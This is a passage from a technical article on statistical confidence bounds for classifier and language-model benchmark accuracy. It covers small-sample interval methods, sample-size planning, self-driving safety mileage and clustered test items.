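The Wald interval's coverage jumps in the same way, but it has no guaranteed minimum. Brown and colleagues found that with 100 trials, the coverage drops four points between true proportions of 0.106 and 0.107, which correspond to accuracies of 89.4% and 89.3%. The drop occurs because the Wald interval for 94 right out of 100 starts at 89.35%, so it contains the first accuracy but not the second. A classifier at this level scores exactly 94 about 4% of the time, so coverage falls by about that much.

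More trials can also make coverage worse. For a classifier with an accuracy of 99.5%, Brown and colleagues calculated that Wald coverage is 94.5% with 591 trials and 79.2% with 592. When a test has exactly one error, the Wald upper limit for the error rate is about 2.96/n, which is just above the true rate of 0.5% when n is 591 and just below it when n is 592. Exactly one error occurs 15.3% of the time, which accounts for the whole drop. Coverage then recovers slowly, reaching 94.8% at 953 trials, and falls to 85.2% at 954.

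Many textbooks allow the Wald interval if the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least 5, or both at least 10. Coverage can still fall below the nominal level when these conditions are met. With a true accuracy of 50% and 40 trials, both expected numbers are 20, yet the nominal 95% interval has coverage of 91.9%.

The coverage of Wilson's interval swings less over most of the range, but it drops near 0 and 1. Agresti and Coull found a minimum coverage of 83.8% with 100 trials, at true proportions of 0.2% and 99.8%. If a classifier gets 99 out of 100 right, the Wilson interval ends at 99.82%. If the true accuracy is just above that, only a perfect score gives an interval that contains it, and a perfect score occurs 83.8% of the time. With larger samples, the drop persists but moves closer to 100%. Someone who needs only a lower bound on a very accurate classifier can ignore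 it, because the intervals that miss the true accuracy lie below it, so their lower limits still hold.

### Adding a random number

A tester can get exactly 95% coverage at every true accuracy by adding randomness to the bound, an idea that Voráček takes from a 1950 paper by W. L. Stevens. After getting 18 out of 20, the tester draws a random number W between 0 and 1 and solves

P(more than 18) + W · P(exactly 18) = 0.05

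If W is 1, this is the ordinary Clopper-Pearson calculation and the bound is 71.7%. If W is 0, the calculation treats a score of 18 almost as if it were 19, and the bound is 78.4%. Any other W gives a bound in between, so the randomized bound is never lower than the ordinary one. The random number fills the gaps between the possible scores, which removes the jumps in coverage. Voráček proves that no other valid lower bound rules out accuracies below the true one more often.

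Because a randomized bound depends on the random draw W, two testers with the same result of 18 out of 20 can report different bounds. A tester who redraws W to get a better bound loses the guarantee, so the procedure has to fix W in advance or record how it was drawn. Randomized bounds make most sense when a program computes huge numbers of them, as in randomized smoothing.

Setting W to ½ every time avoids the randomness and gives a mid-P bound, which is 74.2% here. Mid-P intervals have coverage close to the nominal level on average but no guaranteed minimum, and they are usually close to Jeffreys intervals.

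### A guaranteed minimum or a correct average

Whether extra coverage is a fault depends on what a 95% level means. Agresti and Coull think most practitioners take it to mean average performance over many problems, not worst-case performance. They calculated average coverage with all true proportions weighted equally. With 30 trials it was 97.3% for Clopper-Pearson, 95.2% for Wilson and 87.5% for Wald. At every sample size they reported from 5 to 100, Wilson's coverage was closer to 95% than Clopper-Pearson's over more than 90% of the range of true proportions. Classifier accuracies are rarely spread evenly from 0 to 100%, but the results were similar when they concentrated the weight around a proportion of 10%, which is equivalent to an accuracy of 90%.

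Brown and colleagues agree, calling the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative". They recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for up to 40 trials. Above that, they recommend Agresti-Coull because it is simple and gives results similar to the other two. For language-model tests, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or one based on a uniform prior. Exact intervals are still popular, though. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* lists several recent applied studies that used them.

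Some of the statisticians who commented on Brown and colleagues' paper disagreed with it. George Casella wrote, "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that coverage above the stated level is better than coverage below it. They also pointed out that some exact two-sided intervals, such as the Blyth-Still-Casella interval, guarantee 95% coverage but can be shorter than Clopper-Pearson because they do not limit the error in each tail to 2.5%. With 25 trials, the Jeffreys interval was on average at most 2.5 percentage points shorter than these intervals.

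Brown and colleagues replied that this could still make the exact intervals 8% to 10% longer than the ones they preferred. Their more basic objection was that most statistical models are only approximately true, so guarantees derived from them are also approximate. They accepted that the binomial model is sometimes an exception.

Guaranteed coverage is most useful when the tester draws the classifier's inputs at random. If a benchmark's questions are related to one another, this dependence can easily cause a larger error than the difference between the Clopper-Pearson and Wilson bounds.

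The choice of method matters more for a one-sided bound. The Blyth-Still-Casella interval loses its advantage, which comes from sharing the risk between two tails, and Voráček notes that the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound is the tightest that a non-randomized method can guarantee. The average coverage of two-sided intervals can also be misleading here. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that Wilson's interval misses too often on one side and too rarely on the other, and that the two errors roughly cancel. The Jeffreys interval is more accurate on each side separately.

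The methods give quite different lower bounds for 18 out of 20:

| Method | 95% lower bound | Chance of 18 or more if the true accuracy equals the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 62.6% | 0.7% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 71.7% | 5.0% |
| Wilson | 73.8% | 7.4% |
| Jeffreys | 75.0% | 9.1% |
| Wald | 79.0% | 17.6% |

The last column gives the highest risk of overstating the accuracy when the true accuracy is near each bound. Wilson's lower bound is more likely to overstate the accuracy when scores are low. For 1 right out of 20, the bound is 1.1%, but a classifier with 1.1% accuracy gets at least one of 20 right about 20% of the time.

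A buyer who will reject a classifier below some accuracy threshold, or a developer who certifies a minimum accuracy, should use the Clopper-Pearson lower bound, because a bound that is too high could lead them to accept or certify a classifier that isn't accurate enough. A researcher who publishes many scores and wants the intervals to show typical uncertainty should use two-sided Wilson or Jeffreys intervals. With 900 correct out of 1,000, the choice hardly matters, because every method except Hoeffding's gives a lower bound of 88.3% or 88.4%.

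### Precision, recall and F1

The same formulas work for other metrics that are proportions. For recall, the share of real positives that the classifier finds, n is the number of real positives. For precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, n is the number of positive predictions.

*Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score* (Lam, Gopal and Qian, 2023) gives an example in which the language model BERT classifies 833 posts from a software forum, 87 of which are suggestions. BERT labels 121 posts as suggestions, 77 of them correctly, so it misses 10 suggestions and has 44 false positives.

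| Metric | Right out of n | Observed | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 779 of 833 posts | 93.5% | 91.6% to 95.0% |
| Recall | 77 of 87 real suggestions | 88.5% | 80.1% to 93.6% |
| Precision | 77 of 121 marked posts | 63.6% | 54.8% to 71.7% |

Accuracy has the narrowest interval but is not very informative here, because a program that never marked anything would be 89.6% accurate. The denominator for precision, 121, depends on what BERT marked, but the interval is calculated as if that number were fixed. The precision interval applies only to collections with a similar share of suggestions, because a collection with fewer would produce more false alarms for every correct find.

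F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean. In terms of counts it is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of correct finds, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. For BERT this is 154/208, or 74.0%. It looks like a proportion but is not one, because each correct find counts twice and each mistake once. BERT did not have 208 trials, and putting 154 and 208 into the Wilson formula would treat every correct find as two independent successes.

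The usual remedy is the bootstrap. The tester draws 833 posts at random from the 833 in the test, allowing repeats, and computes F1 on the draw. After a thousand or more draws, the middle 95% of the F1 values form the interval. This simple version often does badly on small tests. In simulations reported in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, its coverage rarely reached 90% on tests of 30 to 100 texts when 10% of the texts were positive. Adding one imaginary text of each kind (a correct find, a false alarm, a miss and a correct rejection) before resampling brought coverage to about 95% in nearly all the simulated conditions.

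The tester can also compute a Bayesian interval for F1. They put a prior on the probabilities of the four kinds of result, update it with the counts, draw many sets of probabilities from the updated distribution and compute F1 for each set. With a prior that treats all combinations of the four probabilities as equally plausible, the interval for BERT's F1 is 66.5% to 79.8%.

For a single category, the tester can also use a binomial interval to get one for F1. Lam and colleagues leave out the correct rejections, which don't affect F1, and consider the share of correct finds among the remaining posts. For BERT this share, F*, is 77/131, or 58.8%. Because F* is a proportion, the tester can compute a Wilson or Clopper-Pearson interval for it. F1 equals 2F*/(1 + F*), which always rises when F* does, so applying this formula to both limits gives a valid interval for F1. It is 66.9% to 80.1% with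 Wilson and 66.5% to 80.5% with Clopper-Pearson. The conversion does not work for macro-averaged F1, the average of the F1 scores for several categories, because no single proportion determines it. The tester needs a bootstrap or Bayesian interval for that.

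## Small samples and how many trials are needed

Tests are often small because correct answers are expensive to obtain. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of CUAD, a set of 510 legal contracts that law students and attorneys labelled at an estimated cost of $2 million. Reporting scores by category can also leave few trials in each category, even when the benchmark is large. FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, had about 300 problems in 23 categories, and some categories had fewer than three. With so few trials, the choice of interval matters a great deal, and sometimes no valid interval can support the claim a tester wants to make.

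### Coverage on small tests

In the simulation described earlier, Bowyer and colleagues drew true accuracies uniformly from 0 to 1 and found that Wald intervals had 92.5% coverage with 100 trials. An exact calculation for the same design gives coverage of only about 77% with 10 trials and 50% with 3. Under this design every score is equally likely, so half of all three-trial tests end with 0 or 3 correct. In those cases, the Wald interval has zero width and misses the true accuracy.

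Bowyer and colleagues compared intervals at equal actual coverage and found that Wald intervals were wider than Wilson or Bayesian ones, so the Wald interval's undercoverage is not offset by a shorter interval.

Classifiers in use tend to have high accuracies, where the Wald interval performs worst. Anglin, in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated tests of 10 to 250 trials at true accuracies of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%. With fewer than 50 trials and a high accuracy, the Wald interval's coverage, nominally 95%, was often below 90% and sometimes below 60%. Wilson's coverage was never below 89% and was usually within 2.5 points of 95%, Agresti-Coull's was never below 92.5%, and Clopper-Pearson's was always at least 95%.

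The binomial formula gives the exact coverage of each nominal 95% interval for a classifier with a true accuracy of 95%:

| Method | 10 trials | 20 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 40.1% | 63.9% |
| Wilson | 91.4% | 92.5% |
| Agresti-Coull | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 98.8% | 98.4% |

A classifier with 95% accuracy gets all 10 trials right 59.9% of the time. The Wald interval then has zero width and excludes the true accuracy, which accounts for almost all of its coverage failures at 10 trials.

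Bowyer and colleagues found zero-width intervals on the 20-question benchmark from the software company LangChain, in which a model has to spell out a string using 26 tools, one for each letter. Other Wald intervals on this benchmark extended past 100%, as they do for any score from 17 to 19 out of 20. Both problems also occurred on a 15-question mathematics competition.

Cutting the interval off at 100% removes the impossible values but leaves the lower limit too high. A common adjustment for small samples is to replace 1.96 with the larger multiplier from Student's t-distribution, but this does not help with a perfect score, because the estimated standard error is still zero. Bowyer and colleagues tried the t-distribution for the difference between two models' accuracies. Coverage improved, but on the smallest tests the intervals were more than 100 percentage points wide.

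### Why the bootstrap fails too

The bootstrap, which resamples the test results, doesn't solve the problem. It doesn't assume a normal distribution, but like the Wald interval, it treats the observed accuracy as if it were the true one. If a classifier gets 20 out of 20 right, every resample contains only right answers, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%.

For 18 right out of 20, the number right in a bootstrap resample follows a binomial distribution with p = 0.9. The middle 95% of that distribution runs from 75% to 100%, so the lower limit is close to Wald's 76.9% and well above Wilson's 69.9%. Drawing more resamples only approximates this distribution more closely. Bowyer and colleagues drew 10,000 resamples for each interval and still found coverage well below the nominal level. In Anglin's simulation, bootstrap intervals from 10 trials covered a true accuracy of 95% only 38.1%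 of the time. The intervals that missed usually had a lower limit that was too high.

The fix described earlier for F1 also works for accuracy if the pseudo-counts are one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer. A score of 20 out of 20 becomes 21 out of 22, so some resamples contain errors and the interval runs from 86.4% to 100%. In the simulation, coverage was acceptable at every sample size and accuracy tested.

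Adding two right and two wrong answers can make the bootstrap interval too low. If a classifier with a true accuracy of 95% gets 13 of 15 right, the adjusted sample is 15 out of 19, and the interval ends at 94.7%, just below the true accuracy. Only scores of 14 and 15 give intervals that contain 95%, so coverage is 83%.

For accuracy itself there is little reason to use any bootstrap, because the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals are easier to compute.

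### Why no cutoff is safe

Bowyer and colleagues agree that the normal approximation works well on tests with thousands of items. They still argue for the alternatives, because these are just as easy to compute, perform no worse on large tests and spare the tester from deciding whether a test is large enough. In their paper's title, they advise against using the approximation with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", a phrase they chose to avoid suggesting a hard cutoff.

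A minimum number of trials is hard to set, partly because the Wald interval's coverage can fall as trials are added, even when the accuracy is not near 0% or 100%. For a true accuracy of 80%, Brown and colleagues calculated coverage of 94.6% with 30 trials and 92.8% with 98.

No fixed cutoff for the number of trials makes the normal approximation reliable for every classifier, because the approximation also depends on the expected number of errors. A classifier with a true accuracy of 99.99% gets 1,000 out of 1,000 right 90.5% of the time, and each of those results gives a zero-width interval at 100%, which excludes the true accuracy. Coverage is therefore only 9.5%.

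In *Fast Universal Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, Chen, Zhou and Aravena (2003) raise the same problem in control engineering, where the aim is to show that a system almost never violates its requirements. They warn that when violations are that rare, coverage can be far below the nominal level even with a very large sample.

The textbook minimum of 5 or 10 expected successes and failures doesn't solve this, even for very large tests. Brown and colleagues proved that as the number of trials grows, the worst coverage among cases that satisfy the rule approaches a limit of at most 87.5% if the minimum is 5, and at most 92.6% if it is 10. A tester also can't check the rule, because the expected number of errors depends on the unknown true accuracy.

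### When every answer is right

A perfect score gives the simplest exact bound. A classifier with accuracy p gets all n trials right with probability pⁿ. The 95% lower bound is the accuracy at which this probability is 5%, and in general

lower bound = α^(1/n)

If a classifier gets 20 out of 20 trials right, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its accuracy is 0.05^(1/20) = 0.861. A classifier that is right only 86.1% of the time would have a 5% chance of a perfect score on this test. Even a perfect score on 20 trials therefore can't show with 95% confidence that a classifier is 90% accurate. If the tester planned a two-sided 95% interval, α/2 = 0.025 replaces α = 0.05 and the lower limit falls to 83.2%.

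Solving the same equation for n gives the smallest test that could possibly support a claim:

n = ln α / ln p

The result is rounded up to a whole number. One wrong answer raises the requirement by more than half:

| Accuracy to show with 95% confidence | Trials needed if all are right | Trials needed if one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

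When failures are rare, it is easier to work with the failure rate f = 1 − p. For a test with no failures, the upper bound on f satisfies (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − f) = −2.996. For small f, ln(1 − f) is very close to −f, so

f ≈ 3/n

If n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. This approximation, called the rule of three, is slightly higher than the exact bound. It gives 15% for 20 trials, where the exact bound is 13.9%, and 1% for 300 trials, where the exact bound is 0.994%. At 99% confidence the numerator is 4.6, because ln 0.01 is −4.6.

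Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A tester who checks 1,000 chatbot outputs and finds none harmful can claim only that the rate of harmful outputs is below 3 in 1,000.

A good classifier can fail such a strict test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, it has a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. Allowing some failures makes a good classifier more likely to pass but requires more trials. With two failures allowed, showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 6,300 trials.

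### Driving to show safety

A well-known use of this calculation concerns self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organization RAND, asked how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They treated each mile as a trial and each death as a failure. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that the cars' rate is no higher would take

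n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years. The choice of a mile as the trial hardly affects the answer. Using half-miles would double the number of trials and halve the failure rate per trial, so the distance would be the same.

The 275 million miles is a minimum, because a real fleet as safe as human drivers would probably have some deaths over that distance. The distance needed rises with the number of deaths:

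| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 10 | 1.56 billion |

Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they are safer than human drivers. If the cars' true death rate is 20% lower, the expected number of deaths would be low enough for statistical significance after about 5 billion miles. But the actual number is as likely to be above the expected number as below it, so the cars would fail the test about half the time. Reducing that risk to 20% takes more than 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the cars are only 5% safer.

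All of these figures treat the human death rate as a known constant, although it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. Kalra and Paddock note that allowing for uncertainty in the human rate would raise the distances further.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND, Volvo and the driver-assistance company Mobileye all based their estimates on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. It proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection does not apply to the estimate of 275 million miles, which comes from the binomial formula. It matters little for the estimate of 5 billion miles, because Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes about 43 deaths over that distance.

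Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars' safety by test-driving them before release. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The required distance is now achievable, but Waymo covered it largely by carrying passengers after release. The formula also assumes that every mile has the same failure rate, which is doubtful when the software and the streets change.

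More frequent failures are much easier to measure. In Atlanta, Waymo counted 86% fewer crashes with injuries than its benchmark for human drivers over 5.4 million miles, a statistically significant difference. Typical drivers would have averaged about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the same distance, and would have had none about 30% of the time. Having no such crashes there would therefore be weak evidence that Waymo's cars are safer.

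### Choosing n for a desired width

A tester who wants to estimate an accuracy to within a margin d on either side can start from the standard error. Setting z standard errors equal to d and solving for n gives

n = z² · p(1 − p) / d²

The formula needs a guess at the accuracy p. With p = 0.9, d = 0.025 and z = 1.96, it gives 554 trials. Because it comes from the Wald interval, it is slightly too low, and Anglin calculated the numbers for the Agresti-Coull interval instead. These are the trials needed for a 95% interval with the stated margin:

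| True accuracy | ±10 points | ±5 points | ±2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78 | 320 | 1,288 |
| 80% | 61 | 245 | 983 |
| 90% | 40 | 145 | 562 |
| 95% | 31 | 93 | 314 |

Halving the margin takes roughly four times as many trials, except at high accuracies and small n, where the added imaginary trials have a noticeable effect. At 95% accuracy and ±5 points, the simple formula gives 73 trials, compared with 93 in the table.

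If the guessed accuracy is too high, the interval will be wider than planned. A tester who expects 95% accuracy and runs 314 trials gets a margin of about 4.4 points instead of the planned 2.5 if the accuracy turns out to be 80%. It is safer to plan for the lowest plausible accuracy. A tester with no estimate can use p = 0.5, which gives the largest n, about 1,540 trials for ±2.5 points.

For recall, n is the number of real positives, so estimating a recall of 90% to within 5 points takes 145 positives. If one text in ten is positive, the tester must label about 1,450 texts to find them, and somewhat more in case the sample has fewer positives than expected.

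A fixed margin in percentage points can be misleading when errors are rare. At 99% accuracy, a margin of one point covers error rates from 0% to 2%, which may include both excellent and unacceptable classifiers. Kalra and Paddock instead set the margin as a fraction δ of the failure rate. When failures are rare, this requires observing about (1.96/δ)² of them. For δ = 0.2, that is about 96 failures, whatever the failure rate. Observing that many takes about 9,600 trials at a failure rate of 1% and about 96,000 at 0.1%.

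### Choosing n to clear a threshold

Often the purpose of a test is to show that accuracy is above some threshold, and the width of the interval doesn't matter. The tester then needs enough trials to make it likely that a good classifier will pass. This probability is called the power of the test. The calculation has four steps:

1. Fix the threshold and the confidence level, such as 90% accuracy with 95% confidence.
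2. Estimate the classifier's true accuracy, preferably from earlier data that will not be part of the test.
3. For each number of errors c, find the smallest n at which the lower bound clears the threshold. This is the smallest n for which a classifier exactly at the threshold makes c or fewer errors at most 5% of the time.
4. Compute the chance that the classifier, at its estimated accuracy, makes c or fewer errors in n trials, and choose the smallest test for which this chance is high enough.

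SciPy's `binom.cdf(c, n, 0.10)` gives the probability for the third step, and `binom.cdf(c, n, 0.05)` gives the one for the fourth if the estimated accuracy is 95%. The results for that case are:

| Errors allowed | Trials | Chance that a 95% accurate classifier passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% |
| 5 | 103 | 59% |
| 10 | 167 | 78% |
| 16 | 239 | 91% |

With 29 trials, a classifier that comfortably exceeds the threshold fails 77% of the time, so failing a test of that size is weak evidence about whether the classifier is good enough. Each of the five tests has at most a 5% chance of passing a classifier whose accuracy is 90% or lower, so the main benefit of a longer test is that a good classifier is less likely to fail.

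More trials don't always make an accurate classifier more likely to pass. With 45 trials, the tester still can't allow any errors, because one error would put the lower bound just below 90%. A 95% accurate classifier gets all 45 right only 10% of the time, so it is less likely to pass than with 29 trials. The tester should use one of the sizes from the third step rather than a round number such as 45 or 100.

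For larger tests, a normal approximation gives a good starting value. Write p₀ for the threshold, p₁ for the estimated accuracy, and z_α and z_β for the normal quantiles that correspond to the two risks, 1.645 for a 5% risk of passing a classifier at the threshold and 0.842 for a 20% risk of failing one with accuracy p₁:

n ≈ [ (z_α · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

For a threshold of 90% and an estimated accuracy of 95%, this gives 184 trials. By the exact calculation, 179 trials are enough. The classifier passes if it makes at most 11 errors, which has an 81% chance of happening if its accuracy is 95%.

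The distance between the estimated accuracy and the threshold has by far the largest effect on the number of trials needed. If the classifier's accuracy is only 92%, the same formula gives about 1,300 trials. If the tester can accept a threshold of 85% for a 95% accurate classifier, about 60 are enough. Kalra and Paddock mention that regulators of self-driving cars could similarly ask for evidence that the cars are at most slightly worse than human drivers, which takes fewer miles if the cars are actually better. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide before the test begins whether the weaker claim is good enough, because lowering the threshold after a failure would raise the chance of accepting a bad classifier.

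## Test items that come in related groups

The sample sizes above assume independent trials. Many test sets contain clusters, which are groups of items that a classifier tends to get right or wrong together, such as several questions about one passage. Four hundred messages from 40 people carry less information than 400 messages from 400 people, so a bound that treats the 40 people's messages as 400 independent trials is too tight.

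### Where clusters come from and when they matter

Reading-comprehension benchmarks ask several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may miss them all. Multilingual benchmarks translate each question into many languages. A collection of messages or therapy transcripts usually holds many texts by the same person, and a classifier may handle that person's way of writing well or badly. Some benchmarks generate items from templates, for example by changing the names and numbers in a school mathematics problem. Near-duplicates, such as two copies of a spam email with different greetings, form unintended clusters. Repeated runs on the same item also form a cluster.

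Whether these groups affect a bound depends on how the tester collected the items. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a result by the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues that the need to adjust for clusters depends on the sampling, and that correlation within clusters is not enough reason to adjust. The groups matter if the messages of one author would come in or drop out together when the test was repeated with new data, as they would if the tester picked 40 authors and then read ten messages by each. If the tester instead draws 400 messages at random from a large archive, each message is a separate draw, even if a few share an author. Anglin simulated this second kind of sampling in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, and ordinary intervals had coverage of about 95%.

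Clusters matter for generalized accuracy, when the classifier will meet new authors, passages or templates, but not for benchmark accuracy, because repeating the test would use the same passages and templates.

To find groups, the tester can start with information the dataset records about each item, such as its author, source document, template or software repository. If the dataset has no such information, searching for items that share long runs of words will find duplicates and many template variants. The tester then measures how strongly the results within each group agree.

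### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

Suppose each cluster has its own success probability, which varies from cluster to cluster around an average of p. The intraclass correlation (ICC, written ρ) is the share of the variance in outcomes that lies between clusters:

ρ = between-cluster variance / (between-cluster variance + within-cluster variance)

Results in the same cluster are independent when ρ = 0 and identical when ρ = 1. Each trial has variance p(1 − p), and two trials in the same cluster have covariance ρ · p(1 − p) because they share the cluster's success probability.

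The number of right answers in a cluster of m trials is a sum of m outcomes. Its variance contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair of different trials:

m · p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) · ρ · p(1 − p) = m · p(1 − p) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the clusters are independent of one another, their variances add up. With G clusters there are n = Gm trials, and dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the observed accuracy:

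p(1 − p)/n · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part before the bracket is the binomial variance, and the bracket is the design effect, a term Leslie Kish introduced for surveys that interview several people in each neighborhood. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would give the same precision.

Even a small ICC can greatly reduce the effective sample size when clusters are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates the design effect for prompts generated from templates with an ICC of 0.1. It is 1.9 for ten prompts per template and 3.4 for 25, so with 25 the effective sample size is only 29% of the nominal one.

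Each additional item per cluster adds less information. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches a limit of G/ρ, so 40 authors with an ICC of 0.1 are equivalent to at most 400 independent messages, however many each author writes. It is better to add authors. The table shows the effect of clustering on 400 texts at an observed accuracy of 90% and an ICC of 0.1. The margins come from the adjusted Agresti-Coull interval described below, and Anglin gives the same figures for clusters of 10 and 50.

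| Authors × texts each | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 × 1 | 1.0 | 400 | ±3.0 points |
| 100 × 4 | 1.3 | 308 | ±3.4 points |
| 40 × 10 | 1.9 | 211 | ±4.3 points |
| 8 × 50 | 5.9 | 68 | ±9.3 points |

When clusters differ in size, testers often use the average size for m, which works if the sizes are similar. For unequal sizes, the same derivation replaces m with the sum of the squared sizes divided by n, which gives large clusters much more weight. If 39 authors wrote 5 messages each and one wrote 205, the average is still 10, but the sum of squares divided by n is 107.5. The design effect is then 11.7 rather than 1.9, and the 400 messages give about as much information as 34 independent ones.

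### Forty authors and a requirement of 86%

A classifier labels 400 messages, ten from each of 40 authors, and gets 360 right. The buyer requires the lower end of the 95% interval to be above 86%. The Wilson interval, which assumes the 400 results are independent, runs from 86.7% to 92.6%, so the classifier passes.

Now suppose that the authors' scores look like this:

| Right out of ten | Authors | Expected if all messages were independent |
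|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 13.9 |
| 9 | 6 | 15.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 7.7 |
| 7 or fewer | 5 | 2.8 |

There are too many perfect scores and too many poor ones for independent trials. A one-way analysis of variance turns this into an estimate of the ICC in three steps:

1. Between authors: take each author's difference from the average score of 9, square it and add up the squares, which gives 66. Divide by the cluster size of 10 and by G − 1 = 39 to get 0.169.
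2. Within authors: for each author, multiply right answers by wrong answers and divide by 10. The sum is 29.4. Divide by n − G = 360 to get 0.0817.
3. Subtract the within figure from the between figure, and divide by the between figure plus (m − 1) times the within figure. This gives 0.0876/0.904 = 0.097.

With the ICC rounded to 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the effective sample size is 400/1.9 = 210.5. A second correction allows for having only 40 clusters from which to judge the variance. It replaces the normal multiplier of 1.96 by the corresponding value of Student's t-distribution with G − 1 = 39 degrees of freedom, which is 2.023. To build this into the Wilson formula, the tester shrinks the sample size further:

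n* = 210.5 × (1.960/2.023)² = 197.7

The Wilson interval for an observed accuracy of 90% with n* trials is 85.0% to 93.4%, so the classifier now fails the requirement. Its errors are the same as before, but the 400 items are weaker evidence that it would do as well on other authors than 400 independent items would be.

The result is sensitive to the ICC. The lower limit reaches 86%, and the classifier passes, only if the ICC is below about 0.033. The tester could not tell with much certainty from 40 authors whether it is, so it is worth reporting this threshold as well as the interval.

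Using the same n* in the Agresti-Coull formula gives 85.0% to 93.5%. It can also be used in the Clopper-Pearson beta quantiles, which accept fractional counts, but the method then loses its coverage guarantee. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calls putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula a first-order heuristic, because the design effect corrects the variance but not the whole distribution.

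A tester who needs a guarantee has two simple options if the authors are a random sample. The tester can pick one message at random from each author and apply the exact binomial bound to those 40 independent trials, but this leaves the other 360 messages unused. Alternatively, the tester can apply Hoeffding's inequality to the 40 author averages, which gives a 95% lower bound of 70.6% whatever the ICC.

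### How much real benchmarks lose

Miller computed standard errors for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks, with and without accounting for clusters. DROP has questions about passages that require some reasoning to answer, RACE-H has reading questions from high-school exams, and MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems translated into ten languages. The last two columns are calculated from the ratios.

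| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | about 2,890 |

RACE-H has about a third as many questions as DROP but measures accuracy more precisely, because it spreads them over more passages, with three or four questions each instead of about 16.

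Variants of the same template can be much more strongly correlated. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests whether language models recommend the right maintenance action for industrial equipment, with about 45 question variants for each maintenance rule. The ICC averaged 0.896 across 30 models. That makes the design effect about 40, so the benchmark is about as precise as 130 independent questions. At an accuracy of 75%, accounting for the correlation increases the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 points, and the benchmark can't separate the three leading models.

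*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which measures how often AI agents act legally under EU law, reports both ordinary and clustered intervals. The researchers wrote 60 requests and had a language model produce nine variations of each, changing only names, numbers and phrasing. For Qwen3 8B, the ordinary 95% interval was 49.5% to 55.9% and the clustered one was 44.5% to 60.8%. For Kimi K2, they were 42.8% to 48.1% and 37.4% to 53.4%. The ordinary intervals make Qwen3 8B look clearly better, but the clustered ones overlap over most of their length.

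Groups that explain variance act as clusters only if a new test would have different groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows this with MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems that fall into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. When each simulated test took all its problems from 12 of the combinations, the ordinary 95% intervals covered the true score only 58% of the time, and the design effect predicted the extra scatter quite well. When every test had the same mix of subjects and difficulties, the intervals covered the true score 99% of the time.

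*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, as clusters when comparing pairs of models. The median ICC of the difference between two models was 0.001, but with about 859 questions per subject, even that nearly doubles the variance. For one pair, the design effect was 31.5. These figures may overstate the uncertainty, since a new version of MMLU-Pro would probably cover the same subjects. Estimates from only 14 clusters are also unstable.

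### Clustered standard errors

Miller's method estimates the variance directly from the data, without the ICC. For each cluster, the tester subtracts the overall average from every score and adds up the differences. To get the clustered standard error, the tester squares these cluster totals, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by n. If a cluster has about the same mix of right and wrong answers as the whole test, its differences nearly cancel and its total is small. If its answers are all right or all wrong, the differences have the same sign and add up.

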